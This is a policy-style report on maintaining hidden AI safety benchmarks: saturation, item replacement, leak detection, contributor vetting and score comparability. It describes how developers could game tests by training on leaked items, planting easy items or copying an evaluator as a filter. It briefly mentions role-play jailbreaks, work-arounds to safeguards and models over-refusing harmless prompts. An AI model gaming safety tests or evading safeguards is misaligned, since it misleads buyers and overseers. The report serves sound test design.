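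Items also stop being useful when every model passes them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 language benchmarks, mostly tests of ability, and found 29 of them saturated, meaning that the best models' scores were too close to tell apart and near the highest that any model had achieved. Older benchmarks were saturated more often, and those put together by experts resisted saturation better. Keeping the test data private made little difference, though this is weak evidence because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. The result makes sense, because developers who can't train on the items can still build better models that pass them.

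Some safety tests are more saturated than others. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) examined six. On Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 hostile dialogues, 67 of 77 models gave safe answers more than 95% of the time. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, 19 of the 77 scored between 95% and 100%. No model scored above 95% on three other tests.

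A high pass rate is not a fault in itself, because the aim is for models to be safe. Spagliardi and colleagues give 95.7% and 99.9% as examples of scores that look similar. On 1,000 items, the first means 43 unsafe answers and the second means one, a difference any buyer would care about. Even an item that every model passes can catch a future model that repeats an old mistake. A body should keep some of these items, but it doesn't need thousands.

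Changes in harm are harder to notice. One interviewee mentioned the recent spread of bad advice about the weight-loss drugs Ozempic and Wegovy, which a test written before the drugs became popular would miss. Another said that online communities keep finding new ways around safeguards. People's idea of an unsafe answer can also change as they get used to chatbots. MLCommons has said it intends to update its prompts as understanding of hazards evolves, for example as AI systems begin to act as agents. Statistics on existing items can't reveal a harm that none of them covers, so staff also have to follow the news, user complaints and incident reports.

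### China's monthly question bank

The simplest way to decide when to replace test items is to set a fixed schedule. Under China's national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025, a company should build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. Both figures appear in the Chinese text, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), and in the English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

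The bank has to cover 31 risks, with at least 50 questions on each of 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14. Those minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so the company can choose the topics of the remaining 870. The company also needs two banks of at least 500 questions each, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. It has to update these monthly too.

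To pass, a model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a random sample of 1,000 or more questions from the main bank. It must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer, so a chatbot that refused everything would fail. AILuminate has no limit on refusing questions that a model should answer.

The monthly interval is a loose requirement. The standard doesn't set how many questions must change, so a company could replace one a month and still keep to the schedule. The interval also appears in an appendix marked "for reference". More importantly, the company writes its own questions, and the standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model before testing it again. Monthly updates can keep a company's self-assessment current, but they can't stop a developer that holds the questions from gaming the test.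 CSET also considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete.

A body that keeps its test items hidden could make its replacement schedule stricter by fixing the share of items it replaces, such as a third every six months. An auditor could then check that the body had done so. But replacing items on a schedule discards some that still work and may leave leaked ones in use for months.

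### Replacing items after a leak

A body can also replace items after an event such as a data breach at a supplier, a model reproducing a canary string, or a tester leaving to work for a developer. It should decide in advance which items it will withdraw in each case, because staff may be tempted to play down a leak in the week before a major release.

After a leak, the body usually needs to withdraw only the exposed items. If files leaked from one of AILuminate's three main suppliers, the test would lose about 4,000 of its 12,000 hidden items. The standard error of a 5% score would then rise from 0.20 to 0.24 percentage points, so the smaller test would be good enough to use while the body brings in replacements. The body should mark any grade it issued after the earliest possible date of the leak as doubtful until it has repeated the test.

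The main weakness of this trigger is that many leaks go unnoticed, such as when a developer's server stores the items by accident.

### MLCommons' plan to measure decline

In April 2026, MLCommons announced a different approach, the Continuous Prompt Stewardship System. It plans to replace AILuminate's prompts when measurements show that they have become less useful, for example because they no longer separate safer systems from less safe ones, nearly every system passes them, or their results increasingly duplicate those of other prompts. After each change, MLCommons would check the balance of the 12 hazard categories, the spread of difficulty and the variety of language, then commission new prompts to fill any gaps. Each prompt would have a record of who wrote it, when and how they wrote it, and why MLCommons included it.

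Only part of MLCommons' process for replacing AILuminate test items was in place when MLCommons announced it. The benchmark already had a reserve set, and MLCommons described agreements that let it send developers thousands of hazardous prompts without triggering their abuse controls. But it described replacing items based on measurements as a plan. It was building the first working parts "throughout 2026" and had not yet published a paper with the full selection criteria.

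MLCommons also reports that AILuminate scores 75 out of 100 for longevity on BenchRisk, a framework for rating benchmarks, against a median of 5 among 26 benchmarks. MLCommons calls BenchRisk independent, but AILuminate's paper includes an early version of BenchRisk's list of failures. A benchmark designed with that list in mind would likely score well.

### How much an item still reveals

MLCommons' measurements draw on item response theory, a statistical method behind exams such as the SAT. It places systems and items on a single scale. A system's position on the scale, θ, represents how safe it is. An item's difficulty, b, is the value of θ at which a system has an even chance of answering safely. Its discrimination, a, describes how sharply that chance rises around b. The probability of a safe answer is

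P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

The information that one answer gives about θ is

I = a²P(1 − P).

An item gives the most information when P is one half, because the answer is then hardest to predict. For a system at θ = 0, an item with a = 1.5 and b = 0 has P = 0.5 and gives 1.5² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.56 units of information. For a much safer system at θ = 3, P is 0.989 and the same item gives 0.024 units, about 1/23 as much, because it is too easy for that system.

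The standard error of an estimate of θ is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information, so a standard error of 0.3 requires about 11.1 units of information. That takes 20 such items for the system at θ = 0 and 455 for the safer system at θ = 3. If the body wrote harder items, with b = 3, testing the safer system would also take only 20.

The same model can help the body tell a leaked item from one that has become too easy. When systems improve, they pass more items overall, but the estimated difficulty of each item stays about the same. When one item leaks, systems pass it more often than their other answers would predict, so its estimated difficulty falls. For example, systems at θ = 0 should answer an item with a = 1.5 and b = 1 safely about 18% of the time. If 12 out of 20 such systems did so, instead of the expected four, the body should suspect a leak. But developers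 might have trained their models on that topic for good reasons, so the body should try a new item on the same topic before drawing a conclusion.

### Limits of the item statistics

The largest study of this method on safety tests supports it with some reservations. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from up to 192 models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 items. Within every benchmark, the most discriminating items were about ten times as discriminating as the least. On three benchmarks, ten items chosen to suit each model estimated the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. But the advantage shrank as the tests got longer, and with 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

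Ten answers are too few to distinguish a chatbot that fails 0.1% of the time from one that fails 1% of the time. For a body with 12,000 items, the statistics are therefore more useful for choosing which items to replace than for shortening the official test. Short tests could still help preserve the items between official runs, because a quick check with 50 items exposes far fewer of them.

Estimates of an item's discrimination are unreliable when few models have answered it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two groups and analysed each separately. The 25 most discriminating AdvBench items in one group kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other, and for HarmBench the figure was 38%. Pulling extreme estimates towards typical values raised these figures to 68% and 76%. MLCommons has tested 109 models, which gives it less data than this study, so it could easily retire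 a good prompt by chance.

A body could also end up measuring the wrong thing. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that three factors, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77% of the differences among models, and that safety could not be reduced to a single scale. Models that refused more of HarmBench's harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones in another benchmark, OR-Bench-Hard. An item may therefore discriminate well only because it separates strict models from lenient ones. If the body kept only the items with the best statistics, the test could gradually start to reward refusal. Setting a minimum number of items for each hazard and adding harmless questions would reduce this risk.

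A prompt's poor statistics may also come from the evaluator. MLCommons cites research by Messing (2026) in which evaluators' disagreement over individual items accounted for 44% to 61% of the variance in safety measurements. MLCommons plans to send such cases to qualified people instead of dropping the prompts, because human judgement often matters most in ambiguous cases. It also wants to report what share of its prompts qualified people have checked.

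Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation for a whole test instead of single items. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap to get R. The saturation index is exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the top scores are almost identical. To keep very large tests from dominating the results, they calculate the error as if each test had only the square root of its real number of items.

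The saturation index depends heavily on whether it is calculated with a test's real number of items. If the best system scores 99% and the fifth-best 97% on a 12,000-item test, the index is about 0.33, or moderate saturation, but it would be almost zero if calculated with all 12,000 items. When Akhtar and colleagues compared the two methods, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five, although the order of the benchmarks changed little. The index can help a standards body decide which tests to renew first, but it shouldn't trigger a replacement automatically.

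| Trigger | What it deals with | What it can miss | What outsiders can check without the items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Slow wear and unnoticed leaks, eventually | A leak just after a replacement date | Whether the body reported a change on each date |
| Event | A known leak or a new harm, at once | Leaks that nobody notices | Only the events that the body announces |
| Measured decline | Items that have become too easy | Harms that no item covers | The method, but not the underlying data |

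The three triggers work well together. The calendar can set a minimum number of items to replace, measurements can help choose which ones, and a leak can override both. A body that relied only on measurements could, if short of money, keep finding that its items were still good enough.

### Spotting a leaked set

The earlier check for training on published sample prompts also works for the whole practice set. Suppose a chatbot gives violating answers to 3% of 1,000 practice items and 5% of 1,000 hidden items. The standard error of the difference is about 0.88 percentage points, so the two-point gap is 2.3 standard errors. If the two sets were equally difficult and the developer had not trained on either, the hidden rate would exceed the practice rate by at least this much about 1% of the time. MLCommons tells developers that the online practice test very closely approximates the official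 one, so such a gap deserves an explanation.

A gap of that size may have an innocent explanation. If a body compares 100 systems from honest developers in each of 12 hazard categories, it should expect about 13 such gaps by chance in the 1,200 comparisons. The developer may have used the practice results to fix real faults, and the fixes may work best on questions like those it studied. It may have changed the product between the two tests or used an open evaluator for the practice run. The hidden items may also be harder, especially if the body has recently replaced them but kept an old practice set.

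A frozen reference system can help test the last explanation. An open-weight model released before anyone wrote the items can't have trained on them. If that model also gives 3% and 5%, the hidden items are probably harder. If it gives 5% on both, the body has more reason to question the chatbot's developer.

Comparing results on practice and hidden items can't reveal a leak that exposed both sets equally. To detect such a leak, the body needs reserve items that no model has seen. The next table shows invented rates of violating answers on the three sets, assuming that the sets are equally difficult and large enough for chance to have little effect.

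| Practice | Hidden | Reserve | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5% | No sign of training on the items |
| 3% | 5% | 5% | Training on the practice set, or repairs that suit it |
| 5% | 3% | 5% | A leak of the hidden set |
| 3% | 3% | 5% | Exposure of both sets |

The check uses up reserve items if the body sends them to a developer's server, so it makes sense to look first for other evidence, such as the pattern of a system's answers. A chatbot that had seen a third of the items might pass difficult ones from that third and fail easy ones from the rest. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested a statistic that detects such unlikely patterns. It flagged at least 80% of runs in which they had told a model to be extra cautious on only some items, but it also flagged 10% of ordinary models. With that rate of false alarms, the statistic is suitable for choosing systems to recheck,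 but not for accusing developers. The researchers also didn't try it on models trained on leaked items.

### Keeping scores comparable

Replacing test items can change a chatbot's score even if the chatbot stays the same. For example, a candidate's rate of violating answers might rise from 4% on the old version of the test to 6% on the new one, while an unchanged reference system's rate rises from 6% to 9%. Both rates rose by half, probably because the new items are harder. The ratio of the candidate's rate to the reference's stays at 0.67, so the candidate keeps its Good grade under AILuminate's rules. If the reference had stayed at 6%, the ratio would have risen to 1.0, and the candidate might have become less safe or have had an unfair advantage on the old items.

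The ratio is somewhat uncertain because chance affects both rates. If the errors are independent, the 95% interval around 0.67 runs from about 0.60 to 0.75 with 12,000 items. With the 1,000 items in a single hazard category, it runs from 0.45 to 0.98, so a sizeable change in one category can go undetected.

A ratio to the reference's count also can't adjust for harder items when a grade has a fixed threshold. AILuminate's Excellent grade allows at most 12 violating answers out of 12,000, regardless of the reference's count. If harder items raised a chatbot's count from 10 to 15, the chatbot would lose the grade even if the reference's count had also risen by half.

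Removing easy items has a similar effect. If a chatbot fails 3% of 12,000 items and the body drops 6,000 that every system passes, the chatbot's failure rate doubles to 6%. The public might think the chatbot had become more dangerous. Its ratio to the reference would stay the same, because the reference's failure rate would double too.

Reference systems have to stay the same for such comparisons to work. Open-weight models are good for this because the body can store a copy and run it with the same settings years later. But AILuminate's reference is supposed to change as the better open models improve. A body can update the reference and still make these comparisons if it first runs the old reference on the new items. Without that run, a body that changed the items and the reference together couldn't tell how much each had affected the grades.

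Items that appear in both versions give a second link. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that item response theory can put systems on a common scale even if they have answered different items. However, two separate analyses may set the zero in different places. If each analysis sets the average system at zero and the newer systems are safer on average, the shared items will look easier in the new analysis. If their average difficulty falls from 0.2 to −0.1 and their discrimination stays the same, the new zero is at 0.3 on the old scale, so the body adds 0.3 to every new estimate before comparing it with an old one.

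Shared items stay in use longest, so they are the most likely to leak. A leak would make them look easier, and the body would then overestimate how safe newer systems are. The body should therefore drop any shared item whose difficulty has changed much more than the others'. It should also check the result against the frozen reference, which doesn't depend on shared items.

Neither way of linking old and new scores helps if the body changes its definition of a violating answer, for instance by no longer requiring a disclaimer on financial advice. If the body has kept the old answers, it can regrade them under the new definition and publish both results. Otherwise, it should start a new series of scores.

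### What a year of new items costs

Suppose a body replaces a third of its 12,000 hidden items every six months, or 8,000 a year. Specialists must write 5% of the new items, such as those on nerve gas. Half the ordinary drafts pass review, but only a quarter of the specialist ones do. All the figures in the table are invented.

| | Ordinary items | Specialist items |
|---|---|---|
| New items a year | 7,600 | 400 |
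| Drafts needed | 15,200 | 1,600 |
| Cost per draft, including review | $15 | $150 |
| Cost a year | $228,000 | $240,000 |

The total is $468,000, or about 8% of the hypothetical $6 million budget used earlier. Specialist items make up 5% of the new items but more than half the cost.

The trigger affects the cost more than any other assumption. If measurements showed that the body needed to replace only 10% of the items every six months, in the same mix, the cost would fall to about $140,000. Replacing the whole set every month would cost $8.4 million, more than the body's entire budget. According to Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness*, ten full-time specialists wrote the 1,000 prompts in the company's retired safety test, and a colleague who had written none of them made the selection. The invented body would need eight sets of that size every year.

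Specialist items may become more expensive. Esposito and Zhang argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) that only the hardest items still separate leading models, and that few people can write them. They use data on more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a company that supplies experts for AI training and evaluation. On average, these professionals earned 15% to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs, and those doing the hardest and scarcest work earned 35% to 50% more. If the cost of specialist drafts rose by half, the total in the invented example would reach $588,000.

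The pay data come from a single company. They show that scarce expertise is expensive, but not that costs rise ever faster as models improve, which Esposito and Zhang assume in their model. That assumption also seems more plausible for advanced mathematics than for most safety items. Almost anyone can write a realistic question about lending money to a relative, although judging the answer may take an expert.

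The body also needs a stock of reserve items, which in this example should hold at least 4,000 for the next planned replacement and another 4,000 in case a supplier's files leak. A much larger stock would be wasteful because the harms could change before the body used it. Staff can test reserve items on open-weight models running on the body's own computers, which provides some item statistics without showing the items to any developer. Those models may be less safe than the leading proprietary ones, so an item that works well on them could still be too easy for the official test.

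### Retiring a test

Many test makers never replace items. Only one of the five developers in Li and colleagues' study regularly updated a benchmark. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to. They cited the cost and the lack of incentives, and they often didn't know whether anyone used their work. One developer, who had originally meant to maintain a benchmark, had put it online and presented it at a conference but couldn't tell whether any company had adopted it.

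The sample is small, and Li and colleagues recruited mainly through their own contacts and social media, so the proportions mean little. But the explanation is convincing, since it is hard to justify spending money on a test that may have no users. A standards body is in a better position because developers come to it for official grades. It may still not know who relies on those grades, so it could ask buyers to register for notices about new versions and withdrawn results.

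Li and colleagues call for academics and companies to agree on when to update or retire a benchmark. The three grounds they suggest are saturation, a change in the meaning of the harm, and a growing difference between the test's prompts and what users ask. They also suggest that bodies such as NIST collect feedback on how people use benchmarks. Shared rules would help readers as well as test makers. Scale AI labels its old safety test "Deprecated (as of January 2025)", which warns anyone who finds the old ranking but gives no reason.

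Developers also have a reason to lobby over which items are retired. Esposito and Zhang point out that whoever controls a benchmark can shape its results by choosing when to retire unfavourable items. A sponsor whose chatbot scores badly on self-harm items might argue that they are out of date. The body should therefore set its retirement criteria before a test run and hide the systems' names from the people who decide which items to retire. It should also publish how many items it removes from each hazard category and why.

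Each version of a test should have an end date, after which developers can no longer advertise its grades as current. The standards body can then publish the harmless items, together with the systems' answers and the evaluator's verdicts. If the evaluator had wrongly failed a system, outsiders could then find the mistake, though too late to help a developer that had already lost a contract because of it.

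## Using open-source code and outside contributors

A standards body can publish a test's software from the start, so outsiders can find faults in the code before the test is retired. Publishing the code reveals almost nothing about the hidden test items. Outsiders can also write items, which helps most with languages and local hazards that the body's staff know little about, but anyone who writes a hidden item could leak it.

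### What a body can publish at little cost

The documentation for *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source platform, shows how to publish a harness without its items. An Inspect test combines a dataset of items, a "solver" that gets an answer to each item, and a "scorer" that grades the answers. The dataset can be a file on the tester's computer, so the tester can publish the solver and keep the dataset private.

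Small faults in a harness can change a grade. Suppose a harness cuts off answers after 300 words, and 15 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers in specialised advice have their disclaimer after that point. Under AILuminate's version 1.0 rules, the evaluator would mark all 15 as violating. If the chatbot has 20 other violating answers and a reference system with shorter answers also has 20, the ratio of the chatbot's violations to the reference system's rises from 1.0 to 1.75, and the chatbot's grade drops from Good to Fair. Anyone who reads the code could find the word limit.

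One of Inspect's standard scorers uses an AI model to grade each answer. Unless the tester names another model, the model under test grades its own answers. This default is convenient for a quick experiment but would be a serious mistake in an official safety test. Because the setting is public, a tester who reads the code can find and change it.

A body can also publish its hazard definitions and grading formula with little risk, and a practice set too if it checks whether models have been trained on it. MLCommons released its 1,200 sample prompts under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse them with credit. It suggests that teachers, policymakers and people writing their own tests could use them. It discourages training on them, but the licence doesn't forbid it.

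### Who maintains Inspect and how changes get in

The UK AI Security Institute released Inspect in May 2024 and now develops it with Meridian Labs, a nonprofit whose founder, JJ Allaire, created Inspect while at the institute. More than 240 people have contributed to it, according to the institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for behaviour such as deception, dropped its own harness after a three-month trial because Inspect had features that would have taken Apollo months to build. In *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, Apollo also praises Inspect's developers for answering questions quickly.

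Outsiders can propose changes to Inspect's code or publish add-ons as separate packages. One outside programmer, who described the work on the funding site Manifund, spent seven months on a project planned for two. The programmer had 28 changes accepted into Inspect and 25 into Inspect Evals, a companion library of ready-made tests.

Inspect Evals, a library maintained by the London nonprofit Generality Labs, stopped accepting code for new evaluations on 8 May 2026. It had grown from a handful of examples to more than 120 evaluations, and the maintainers found that they couldn't keep checking every submission thoroughly. According to the library's *About the Register*, authors now keep their code in their own repositories, and the library lists a link to it.

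The link must point to a fixed version of the code, so an author can't change the code after the review. Software first checks that this version exists and is public. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, then checks that the test can run, matches its description and contains no malicious code, such as code that steals passwords. The maintainers of Inspect Evals can overrule Claude, and authors can appeal to them. This human check is important because many people use the library to test Claude itself.

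By November, the maintainers were accepting code changes only from people they had already approved. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), anyone else who finds a fault should report it and upload logs that show it. A standards body with a hidden test set could copy this rule, as long as outsiders take their logs from practice runs.

The register suits researchers, because most of its quality checks inform users without blocking a submission. It would suit an official safety test less well, since a city buying a chatbot is unlikely to read the results of those checks. Maintenance also takes money, even when contributions are free. When the nonprofit Arcadia Impact ran Inspect Evals, it asked donors on Manifund for $50,000 to keep the library going while it looked for other funders.

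The owner of a harness decides which changes to accept, so ownership matters even when the code is public. In October 2025, Anthropic launched Petri, an open-source tool that tests models for deception and similar behaviour. It later handed Petri to Meridian Labs, explaining that it wanted people across the industry to see the results as neutral. Anthropic uses Petri to assess its own models, so a rival would have had good reason to distrust it if Anthropic could change it at will.

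A testing body still has to be careful with public code, because the harness handles every hidden item in readable form. A malicious change could send all 12,000 items to a stranger. Inspect also changes quickly. The release history in the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) lists ten versions between 3 and 26 September. The testing body should therefore choose one version, have its own staff review it, and run it on a computer that can connect only to the system under test. It should also publish the version number with each grade.

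### Why the official evaluator is a harder case

The official evaluator is software too, but if it were public, a developer could copy it into a filter. A possible compromise is to publish each evaluator after a new one has replaced it. Outsiders could then study its mistakes and ask for corrections to old grades.

This works only if the new evaluator makes different mistakes from the old one. In the earlier example, a chatbot gave 1,200 unsafe answers to 12,000 items, and a copied evaluator blocked all but 200 of them. Suppose the copy is last year's evaluator, and this year's misses half of the remaining 200. The official test then reports 100 unsafe answers, or 0.8%, when the true rate is 1.7%. If this year's evaluator misses all 200, the test reports zero. Before publishing the old evaluator, the body should run both evaluators on the same human-labelled answers and count the unsafe ones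 that both miss.

### MLCommons' move to qualified contributors

MLCommons now thinks it relies too narrowly on contracted suppliers, because this concentrates expertise in a few organisations and limits how quickly it can get new prompts and how varied they are. In April 2026 it announced a plan for replacing prompts, under which it will also take them from its own staff, volunteers at member organisations, hired specialists and members of the public whose identity it has confirmed. Each contributor will have to qualify in documented stages, and MLCommons will record their status at every stage. It has not yet published the stages.

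MLCommons compares the plan to Wikipedia, where trusted editors can do more than newcomers. The comparison is only partly convincing, because millions of people can read and correct a Wikipedia article, while only a few are allowed to see a hidden prompt. The plan therefore has to rely much more than Wikipedia does on making sure writers are qualified.

Volunteers from member organisations pose a separate problem, because the members include companies whose chatbots MLCommons grades. If a developer's employee writes a hidden prompt, that employee knows part of the test their employer's chatbot will take. Limiting developers' committee seats doesn't prevent this. MLCommons could accept these volunteers' prompts for the practice set only, where their knowledge of real failures would still be useful.

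The plan would make the test questions more varied. A machine-translated question about a cousin's bakery tests only whether a chatbot can handle an English speaker's problem in another language. A Kenyan is more likely to ask whether to put the year's school fees into a chama, an informal savings group. A chatbot that answers the bakery question carefully may still give reckless advice about the chama.

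### The African Trust and Safety benchmark

A contest can produce such questions quickly. In March 2026, the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, and Zindi, a platform for data scientists, invited people across Africa to try to get unsafe responses from language models in African languages. They published the result on 29 July. According to Tech.Africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages*, 320 participants submitted more than 42,000 attempts, and 4,216 of these, from 307 people, passed validation. In the validated attempts, participants asked for harmful instructions, help with illegal activity, misinformation and unsafe medical advice, among other things. Their most common technique was role play.

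About nine in ten attempts failed validation, so review was probably a large part of the work. At ten minutes each, reviewing 42,000 attempts would take 7,000 hours, or nearly four years for one full-time employee. Software that removed half of them as duplicates would save 3,500 hours. A body that opens its test to the public has to budget for reviewing unusable items as well as paying contributors.

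The contest also attracted far more speakers of some languages than of others. Swahili accounts for 33.4% of the tests, or about 1,400, and Akan for 3.2%, or about 135. If a chatbot fails 10% of the time in both languages, the standard error is 0.8 percentage points in Swahili and 2.6 in Akan. A measured failure rate of 10% in Akan could therefore mean a true rate anywhere from 5% to 15%. A standards body could pay more for tests in languages with few tests, or stop accepting Swahili tests once it has enough.

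All 4,216 tests are public, so contributors cannot leak them. Any developer can also train on them, which makes them a poor basis for official grades, though they are good for practice. The organisers published no results for individual models. Tech.Africa maintains that native speakers writing in context are the only practical way to find gaps in these languages. A standards body could also hire native speakers under contract, but it would struggle to find 307 of them within five months.

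### PeerBench's hashes and deposits

PeerBench, a proposal by Wohnig and colleagues with an early prototype online, would let outsiders write hidden tests without a central body to vouch for them. It works as follows:

1. A contributor proves their identity, for example with a university email address, and ideally pays a deposit.
2. The contributor writes a test with its scoring program and registers a hash of both.
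3. The contributor runs the test once on each registered model and stores the answers.
4. At least three reviewers, chosen at random, see small random parts of the test and rate it from −1 to 2. The ratings determine how much the test counts.
5. When the test retires, PeerBench publishes all of it with the answers and reviews, and anyone can check it against the hash.

The hash stops a contributor from rewriting a test after seeing which models do well, but not from showing the test to a developer before anyone runs it. Wohnig and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy depends on honest contributors. A short prompt also needs secret random text added before hashing, because otherwise a developer could guess likely prompts and check each guess against the hash.

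PeerBench shows reviewers the tests as images to make copying harder, but a phone or an AI model can turn an image into text in seconds. It also requires contributors to put down a deposit, which they lose for misconduct. A deposit large enough to deter someone on a developer's payroll would exclude many students and volunteers, including speakers of languages the test does not cover.

The suggested weight of a test is

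w = max(0, 0.7q + 0.3 × min(2, ρ ÷ 100)),

where q is the average review and ρ is the contributor's reputation, which grows with every well-rated test. A newcomer with no reputation whose test earns a 1 gets a weight of 0.7. A contributor with a reputation of 200 gets 0.6 for a test that earns a 0, and still gets 0.25 for one that earns −0.5. A bad test by an established contributor can therefore count towards a model's score. Wohnig and colleagues present the formula as an example that may change, and a simple fix would be to give no weight to any test with an average below 1.

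Reviewers earn reputation by agreeing with the consensus, and they can see one another's reviews. The only reviewer to notice a mistake would lose reputation for pointing it out, and many would therefore copy earlier reviews. The body should hide each review until all of them are in, and reward reviewers for finding faults that later turn out to be real.

### How the chance of a leak grows

If each person who sees hidden items has a 1% chance of leaking them while they are in use, and people leak independently, the chance of no leak among n people is 0.99ⁿ. That is 61% for 50 people and 5% for 300, about the number who contributed to the African benchmark. A leak would therefore be almost certain if a body let 300 contributors read its whole hidden set.

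The damage falls sharply if contributors see only their own items. If 300 people write 40 items each, about three of them will leak, and the body will lose about 120 of its 12,000 items, or 1%. With 50 people writing 240 items each, the average loss is the same, because a leak is less likely but each leak is larger. The larger group is safer against large losses, with far less than a 0.1% chance of losing more than 400 items.

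Reviewers increase the risk of a leak. If three other contributors review each item, four people know it, and the chance that at least one of them leaks it is 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%.

| Who sees the 12,000 items | Chance of at least one leak | Items exposed on average |
|---|---|---|
| 50 people see all of them | 39% | 4,700 |
| 300 people see all of them | 95% | 11,400 |
| 300 people see only the 40 they wrote | 95% | 120 |
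| 300 people see their own 40 and review 120 others | 95% | 470 |

Leaking 120 items hardly affects a score. If a chatbot fails 5% of all items and its developer trains it to pass every leaked one, its failure rate drops to 4.95%. That drop of 0.05 percentage points is much smaller than the ordinary error of 0.2 points.

These figures leave out the risk from the website that collects the items. If the website stores every item and has a 1% chance of a break-in, it adds as much expected loss as all 300 writers combined. The figures also assume that people leak independently, which is not true of contributors who share drafts in a group chat. The body should move each item off the website as soon as it arrives and ban contributors from discussing drafts with one another.

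### Planted items

Someone who works for a developer might submit items that the developer's chatbot is sure to pass. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 items in a hazard category are planted this way, and the chatbot fails 5% of the other 800. It gives 40 violating answers, instead of the 50 it would give if it failed 5% of all 1,000. If the reference system gives 30 in both cases, the ratio of the chatbot's violating answers to the reference system's falls from 1.67 to 1.33, and the chatbot's grade rises from Fair to Good.

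A contributor can also hurt a rival by choosing items that the rival's chatbot fails. The same bias can arise by accident when a contest accepts only prompts that a particular model fails. Wohnig and colleagues give the example of two equally good models that each solve half of all tasks. A test made only of tasks that the first solves and the second fails would make the first look far better. A standards body should therefore accept items because they are realistic and clear, whether or not a particular chatbot fails them.

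Wohnig and colleagues hope to catch planted items by comparing a model's results across contributors. This is unreliable when each person contributes only a few items. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 5% has a 13% chance of passing all 40 items from a given contributor, so about 39 of 300 such contributors would look suspicious by chance.

Randomly assigning reviewers has limits too. If a developer secretly controls a fifth of a large pool of reviewers, it will control at least two of the three reviewers on about 10% of the items it plants.

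Capping each contributor's share works better than either method of detection. If no contributor may write more than 1% of a category, one person can plant at most ten of 1,000 items, which would reduce the chatbot's 50 violating answers by half an answer on average. The cap has to apply to the combined contributions of everyone paid by the same employer or other funder. Otherwise, a developer could again plant 200 items by having 20 people contribute ten each.

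### Admitting a contributor and an item

A body could admit a contributor in four steps. The numbers here and in the steps for items are suggestions.

1. **Check who they are.** The body confirms the person's identity and asks about employers, clients and shares. Anyone with ties to a developer may write practice items only.
2. **Sign an agreement.** The contributor gives the body ownership of the items and promises not to reuse them, share them or paste them into a commercial chatbot.
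3. **Write a trial batch.** The contributor writes 20 practice items using the public hazard definitions. If reviewers accept at least eight, the person may write more practice items.
4. **Move on to hidden items.** After 50 accepted practice items, the contributor may write hidden ones, up to the 1% cap, but still can't see anyone else's.

Suppose a Kenyan teacher has passed all four steps and submits the question about school fees and the chama, written in Swahili. The body would handle it like this:

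1. **Record it.** The body stores the question offline with its author and date, then gives the teacher a hash of the text with secret random text added. The teacher can later prove authorship, and the body can't quietly change the wording.
2. **Look for copies.** Software on the body's own computers compares the question with public tests and earlier submissions.
3. **Review it.** Two Swahili speakers without ties to a developer separately judge whether the question is realistic, which hazard it covers and what a safe answer would include. If they disagree, a third decides.
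4. **Try it out.** Staff run it on open-weight models on the body's own computers and check the usual measures of item quality.
5. **Assign it at random.** A random draw places the question in the hidden set or the reserve set, or leaves it unused. The body pays the teacher for any accepted question but doesn't disclose the outcome, so even a leak of all the teacher's drafts wouldn't reveal which ones are in the test.
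6. **Publish it on retirement.** The body releases the question with the random text, the reviews and, if the teacher agrees, the teacher's name. Anyone can then recompute the hash and challenge the reviewers' decision.

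## Checking a test that outsiders cannot read

Once a body retires a test item, anyone can read and challenge it. But mistakes in the items still in use, or in the evaluator, can distort grades for months before outsiders can notice them.

Even a few faulty items can change a system's grade. Suppose 13 of AILuminate's 12,000 hidden items are so badly worded that the evaluator fails every answer to them. No system could then earn an Excellent grade, which allows at most 12 violating answers. Faulty items also make systems look more alike. If a chatbot gives 32 violating answers in a category and the reference system gives 20, the ratio is 1.6 and the chatbot's grade is Fair. Adding ten faulty items that both systems fail would raise the counts to 42 and 30, which would lower the ratio to 1.4 and raise the grade to Good.

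### The faults in a public coding test

Outsiders can't count the faults in a hidden test, but SWE-bench Verified, a public test of coding ability, gives some idea of how many can survive expert review. It has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. For each one, a model reads a description of a bug and writes a fix, which must pass automatic checks that the model can't see. OpenAI created the test in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems.

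That review missed many faults, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI re-examined 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, this time with at least six engineers on each. It found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the full set. In 35.5% of the 138, the checks rejected correct fixes for lacking some unnecessary detail, and in 18.8% they required features that the description never mentioned. The rate among the other 362 problems is probably lower, because OpenAI had picked the ones that gave its model trouble.

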